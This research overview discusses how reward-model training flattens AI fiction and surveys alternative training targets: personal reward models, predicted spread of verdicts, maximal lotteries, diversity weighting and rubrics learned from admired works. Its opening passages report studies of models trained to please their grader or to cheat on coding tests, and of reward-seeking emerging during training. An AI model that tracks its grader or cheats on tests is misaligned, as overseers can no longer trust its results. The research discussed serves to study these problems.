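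The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned the same way. In another check, a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points on one feature, compared with 33 for the original.

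### From code to stories

The coding experiments resemble creative work in that the choice between loops and comprehensions, or between single and double quotation marks, is a matter of style with no correct answer. The later versions of o3 still followed the grader's preferences more closely than earlier ones did. Reward models are the usual graders for fiction, and Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which models that had learned reward models' preferences from documents then acted on them.

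Coding tasks also differ from requests for fiction in many other ways. For example, they often contain visible signs of grading, such as unit tests, which a request for a ghost story usually lacks. The o3 evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of task they tested, and suggest that a model trained on conversations may be most aware of rewards in conversations. The overused images in AI fiction don't show that a model is tracking its grader, because training on scores alone can amplify a slight stylistic tendency into a uniform style, even if the model has no representation of a grader.

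Researchers could adapt the design to fiction by teaching one copy of the model that graders favor twist endings while readers prefer quiet ones, and another copy the reverse. This would separate graders' approval from readers' approval. Quality itself is harder to include, because the documents describe what particular groups prefer. A policy that simply wrote well would show a small gap, but so would one that failed to recall the documents while writing. Højmark and colleagues had trouble with such recall even in coding, and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

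The rest of a model's training may matter too, since an assistant that writes stories has often also been trained with rewards for code and mathematics. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

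An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills. A local skill, such as ending a story with a twist, earns reward on one kind of task. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward on all of them, so success on one task can strengthen the habit on the others. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out rare, provided it earns more reward on average than local skills do and carries over between tasks at least as well. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that local skills never help a model that is reasoning about reward.

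One commenter on the post objected that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Good prose likewise helps with ghost stories, sonnets and essays, so training on varied writing prompts need not favor attention to the grader. If training also includes code and mathematics, good prose no longer helps with every task, because it does not help code pass unit tests. A general disposition to do each task well would still be rewarded on all of them, except where a grader rewards something else. Those exceptions are probably more common in fiction than in mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

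## What could a system be trained toward instead of the average verdict?

A policy that closely follows its grader can be no better than what the grader measures, and a standard reward model measures something close to an average verdict. Researchers have tried replacing that average with a model of each reader, a prediction of how much readers will disagree, a varied set of outputs, or a collection of admired works. Developers could also keep using human verdicts but collect them more carefully.

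### One model for each reader

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, gathered data to train personal reward models. Sixty people each compared 100 pairs of short extracts, mostly from novels, poems and forum stories, with some AI writing. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly (average kappa 0.14). The researchers trained a small reward model for each person on 90 of that person's choices and tested it on the other 10.

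The personal models predicted 75.8% of choices, while a similar model trained on the majority verdicts predicted 67.7% of those. With only 15 choices per person, the personal models still predicted about 70%.

This comparison favors the personal models. The researchers tested each model after each of ten passes through its training data and reported the best result. Each personal model had only ten test pairs, so luck can raise its best score substantially. If ten models guessed independently, the best would get 74% right on average. Successive versions of one model are far from independent, so the actual boost from luck is smaller, but it is still larger than for the pooled model, which had about 200 test pairs. Logistic regression, a simpler method which involved no such selection, predicted about 62% of individual choices. OpenAI's o4-mini, given no examples, predicted the majority verdicts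 about as well as the trained model.

Personal models may also make little difference to many readers. Most of the sixty readers had fairly mild preferences, although one liked dialogue so much that the analysis put that person alone in a separate group. Survey answers about reading habits and tastes did little to improve predictions.

A system could be trained toward the judgments of a group of similar readers, as a compromise between the average verdict and each individual's. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a model to each reader's judgments and, without using information about readers' backgrounds, found two clusters, one mostly of general readers and one mostly of literary experts. But the general readers and the experts came from different datasets, so the clusters may partly reflect differences in the texts they read.

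A personal model deals with private taste but depends on that taste being stable. Chung and colleagues describe no repeated comparisons, so we can't tell how many of the unpredicted choices the readers would have made again. Hume's reader, who loves Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, would need more than one model. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which also studies personalization, has AI judges play particular readers, such as a magazine's fiction editor who values restraint and precision. The instructions tell the judge to apply its criteria consistently, which makes the test of the method cleaner but builds in a stability that real readers may lack.

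### Predicting the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output, a method they call distributional preference learning. Part of the motivation is that win rates give too little weight to strong feelings. Let $u(a,z)$ be how much a reader in context $z$ likes output $a$. Average liking and the average win rate can both be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[g_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

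For average liking, $g_z$ leaves the number unchanged. For the win rate, it converts the number into the share of all outputs that this reader likes less. If a bereaved reader already likes a poem more than 98% of all outputs, liking it even more can raise its win rate with her by at most two percentage points.

The simplest version gives each output a mean score and a standard deviation. Labels that record only the winner cannot determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore used labels that also record ties and the strength of each preference. In their model, a judge reports a tie if her reactions to the two outputs differ by less than half a point, and a strong preference if they differ by at least 1.5. The following two groups of readers would look the same if they had to pick a winner:

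| | Mild preferences | Strong, opposed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in favor of A | 0.4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 1 | 5 |
| Pick A when forced to choose | 66% | 66% |
| Report a tie | 36% | 7% |
| Strongly prefer A | 14% | 54% |
| Strongly prefer B | 3% | 24% |

On one of Zhang and colleagues' two collections of labels, their new model predicted individual choices about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at finding pairs on which judges strongly disagreed. Given one such pair and one without strong disagreement, it would rate the first as more divisive 61.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would do so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model they trained by the original method, which uses only the winner, predicted just 53.3% of choices correctly.

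The best version still gets nearly four in ten of these comparisons wrong. A developer also has to decide what to do about the disagreement that version finds. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs or handling them specially, but for fiction, removing them could discard much of the evidence about ambitious work. The predicted spread also mixes differences in taste with careless answers.

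### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would drop the single score altogether. Their proposal uses a maximal lottery, a voting rule that chooses a probability for each output instead of one winner. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer output $a$ to output $b$, minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if, for every rival policy $\pi'$,

$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, M_{ab}\, \pi'(b) \ge 0$$

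If people vote between one output drawn from each policy, the rival therefore cannot get more votes on average. To train such a policy, developers need a model that takes two outputs together and predicts which one people would prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing method of this kind, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery. In their controlled experiments, it followed majority preferences more reliably than standard training did.

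With the five voters and three colors described earlier, the lottery always picks blue, the majority's favorite. Adding a clumsier draft of one story cannot push that story to the top. When preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three readers and three stories, each story gets a probability of one third. The Bradley-Terry model's equal scores are more fragile, because a chance error that raised one score by 0.1 would lead the ideal policy with $\beta = 0.05$ to write that story 7.4 times as often as either of the others, if the starting model wrote all three equally often.

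The lottery often involves no randomness. If 51% of readers prefer one poem to every alternative, it picks that poem every time, and the other 49% never get one they prefer. The lottery corrects distortions in how training combines votes, but when there is a majority winner, it does not protect minority tastes or produce variety.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

A developer who wants variety can instead reward it directly. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of deviation to direct preference optimization. A training example's deviation is its average distance in meaning from the other examples for the same prompt. Preference pairs count for more when the winning text has a higher deviation.

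Suppose ten poems about grief have each won a comparison. Nine describe an empty chair, and the tenth describes filling in a dead parent's tax return. Any two chair poems are 0.1 apart, and the tax poem is 0.6 from each of them. A poem's deviation is its average distance from the other nine, so each chair poem's deviation is $(8 \times 0.1 + 0.6)/9 \approx 0.16$ and the tax poem's is 0.6. Weighting the poems by deviation gives the tax poem 30% of the total weight instead of 10%. Chung and colleagues' best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the variety of a collection of human writing, with quality similar to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

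Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the idea to four qualities. They multiply each pair's loss by

$$\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma$$

where $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are the winner's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and the developer sets the four weights. Diversity compares the winner with other winners. Novelty measures how unusual its mix of word meanings is, surprise how improbable a language model finds it, and quality is a score from an existing reward model. The training data were 42,058 pairs of human responses to creativity tests.

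Training for diversity, novelty or surprise raised whichever one was targeted. Adding a term for quality improved quality but lowered the targeted measure. In 320 comparisons, people judged which of two short texts was more creative. The version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise together beat all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o, and the version also trained for quality did slightly worse. People might have chosen differently if asked which text they would rather read, and the automatic tests used the same measures of diversity, novelty and surprise as the training.

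Both methods give extra weight only to texts that have already won a comparison, so an original poem that judges reject gains nothing. Neither method checks whether the policy's own outputs differ from one another. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train for both quality and variety of meaning, using a measure that favors sets of dissimilar items. For two equally good outputs with similarity $s$, the basic form of this measure is proportional to $1 - s^2$. This factor is 0.10 for near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.91 for outputs with a similarity of 0.3.

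Other researchers try to recover the base model's variety. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a model to insert a marker that makes the text after it freer and more like a base model's. People rated its stories as more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model on a varied collection of creative writing before any reinforcement learning. Training this early makes sense if much of the variety can disappear before preference training begins, as it did with Olmo 3.

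All these methods depend on how they measure variety, because a policy can write poems about many different subjects and still end every one with the same consolation. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity.

### Learning from admired works

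A system can learn from good writing itself as well as from people's verdicts. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books teaches it to imitate them, while *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, uses expert writing to build a reward. The paper first showed that ordinary AI judges would make a poor reward. Two leading models preferred AI-written sections of research papers to the published originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard AI-written rubric, the AI version scored higher every time.

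Their method assumes that the expert's text is better and looks for a rubric that agrees:

1. A model reads the text leading up to an expert's passage and writes its own continuation.
2. An AI system follows a general set of instructions to write a rubric for that passage, and an AI judge scores both versions.
3. Another AI system revises the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favor. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times.
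4. Reinforcement learning trains the writing model on the resulting rubrics.
5. The process starts again with the trained model, and stops when no new rubric can find a gap.

For research papers, the early rubrics listed facts that a section should mention, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper. The revised rubrics rewarded knowing what to leave out. On a scale where the expert's text scores 10, training raised a mid-sized model from 8.1 to 9.6 on papers, from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories and from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia articles. No other model scored above 6.8 on stories. In small blind tests, the researchers who invented the method preferred the trained model to the original in 16 of 18 comparisons of paper sections and 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. These tests are encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own method and did not compare the model with the human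 writers.

The score for stories is also less reliable than it looks. For papers, one round of training raised the model's score on the first set of rubrics to 11.0, above the human experts' score, but lowered its score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round fixed this. The story model had only one round, and the researchers tested it with rubrics from the same instructions they had used in training, though with a different judge. Its average sentence length had grown from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation brought the average down to 20 and left the rubric score at 8.2, so the rubrics had not penalized the longer sentences.

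The researchers also tried training the writer and the rubric generator at the same time. The gap between the scores of human and AI text collapsed, meaning that the generator could no longer write rubrics that told them apart. The model's writing did improve, rising from 2.8 to 6.0 on the earlier fixed rubrics, but this was still well below the human score of 10. This suggests that the gap closed partly because the generator missed remaining differences, so a vanishing gap is a poor sign that training is finished.

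Using admired works avoids the inconsistency of judges who read two texts once and click on one, but it is still subject to path dependence, because people had to admire the works first. For the stories used to develop and test the rubrics, the researchers chose out-of-copyright novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. Prize juries know something about authors' reputations, and the Queen Elisabeth piano competition showed that a lucky ranking can help a career. The researchers favored each author's less popular books to reduce the chance that models had memorized them. This also reduces the influence of a book's own fame, but not of its author's. For papers, an AI model picked the best-written examples, so no human reputation was involved, but the selection depends on how that model judges writing.

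A rubric learned from novels chosen partly by luck could still reward good writing, as long as the novels are all good. Even in the Music Lab experiment, the worst songs rarely became hits. A preference shared by prize judges is a more serious problem than luck, because the rubrics may reward it as if it were quality. The rubrics could also reward the habits of early twentieth-century prose, since every admired novel is old and every competing text is new. Scoring forgotten novels from the same period would test this. If they scored as well as the prizewinners, the rubrics would be detecting age or human authorship rather than the quality that won the prizes.

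### Collecting better verdicts

Some of the instability comes from how developers ask. Judges can work alone, without seeing votes or authors' names, and read the two texts in random order. Developers can also ask for some verdicts twice, which makes it possible to separate private taste from inconsistency. Suppose reader $j$ would choose the first poem in a pair with probability $p_j$ each time she saw it. If her answers are independent, the difference between how often readers agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other is

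$$A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{others}} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_j)$$

averaged over pairs. The kappa of 0.14 in *LiteraryTaste* corresponds to about 57% agreement between readers if their choices were balanced. If those readers had matched their own earlier choices 71% of the time, the variance would be 0.07, so readers' chances of choosing a given text would typically differ from the average by 26 percentage points. If they had matched themselves only 57% of the time, personal models would have had nothing to learn.

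Chung and colleagues paid each person \$100 for 100 comparisons and a survey, so repeating 20 comparisons would add about \$20 per person. Sixty people would supply 1,200 repeats, enough to measure average self-agreement to within about three percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if people differ a lot in consistency.

A judge who sees the same pair again within the hour may remember her answer, while after a month her taste may have changed. Using both intervals would help separate slips from changes of mind. Delayed re-reading could also catch writing that impresses only once. A developer might ask the judge which of two poems she would choose to read again, or have her compare two sets of ten poems, each written by a different policy. Comparing sets would record her reaction to an image repeated across poems, which no single comparison can do.

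A "no preference" option reduces forced choices, but its wording affects how often people use it. *LiteraryTaste* let people answer "unsure", while the instructions in *The Missing Coefficients* allow a tie only when two stories are effectively equivalent. Developers should also keep these answers. The Bradley-Terry models in *LiteraryTaste* discarded them, but Zhang and colleagues used ties in their model to estimate how much readers differ.

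Such designs would make it easier to identify slips, empty answers and herding. The evidence that they lead to better writing is still indirect. The designs also don't settle whose verdicts to collect, and they cannot stop readers' tastes from changing as AI prose becomes more common.

### A short poem about grief

Suppose a user asks for a short poem about grief, and the starting model writes two kinds equally often. One rhymes and offers comfort. The other describes a dead father's number, still saved in a phone, and offers none. In a standard collection of labels, 60% of choices favor the comforting poem. With $\beta = 0.05$, ordinary training multiplies its odds by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, so nearly every user gets comfort. The alternatives would work out roughly as follows:

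| Training target | Likely result | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The individual reader | The kind this user has usually chosen | Her past choices may not predict what she wants after a death |
| The spread of verdicts | A warning that readers differ, if the model detects it | The developer still has to choose a poem |
| A maximal lottery | Comfort every time | The 40% lose every vote |
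| A varied set | Both kinds, and perhaps others | A single request may bring the wrong one |
| Admired works | Whichever kind is closer to admired poems | Admiration may reflect period or reputation |
| Better-collected verdicts | Depends on how firm the 60% turns out to be | Those who answered may not be grieving |

If the 60/40 split reflects firm preferences, giving everyone a comforting poem satisfies 60% of users, while an even mix satisfies only 50% on a single request. But a user who asks for three poems from the even mix has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one of the kind she prefers, whereas three comforting poems would still satisfy only 60% of users. A personal model that chose correctly 62% of the time, as the simpler ones did on literary extracts, would barely improve on giving everyone a comforting poem.

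Repeating the comparisons could show whether readers stick to their choices. If they often reversed them, the 60% would be a poor reason to give up either kind of poem. If their choices held, the system could write one of each and let the user pick. That choice would at least come from someone who wanted the poem, though she might choose differently a month later.
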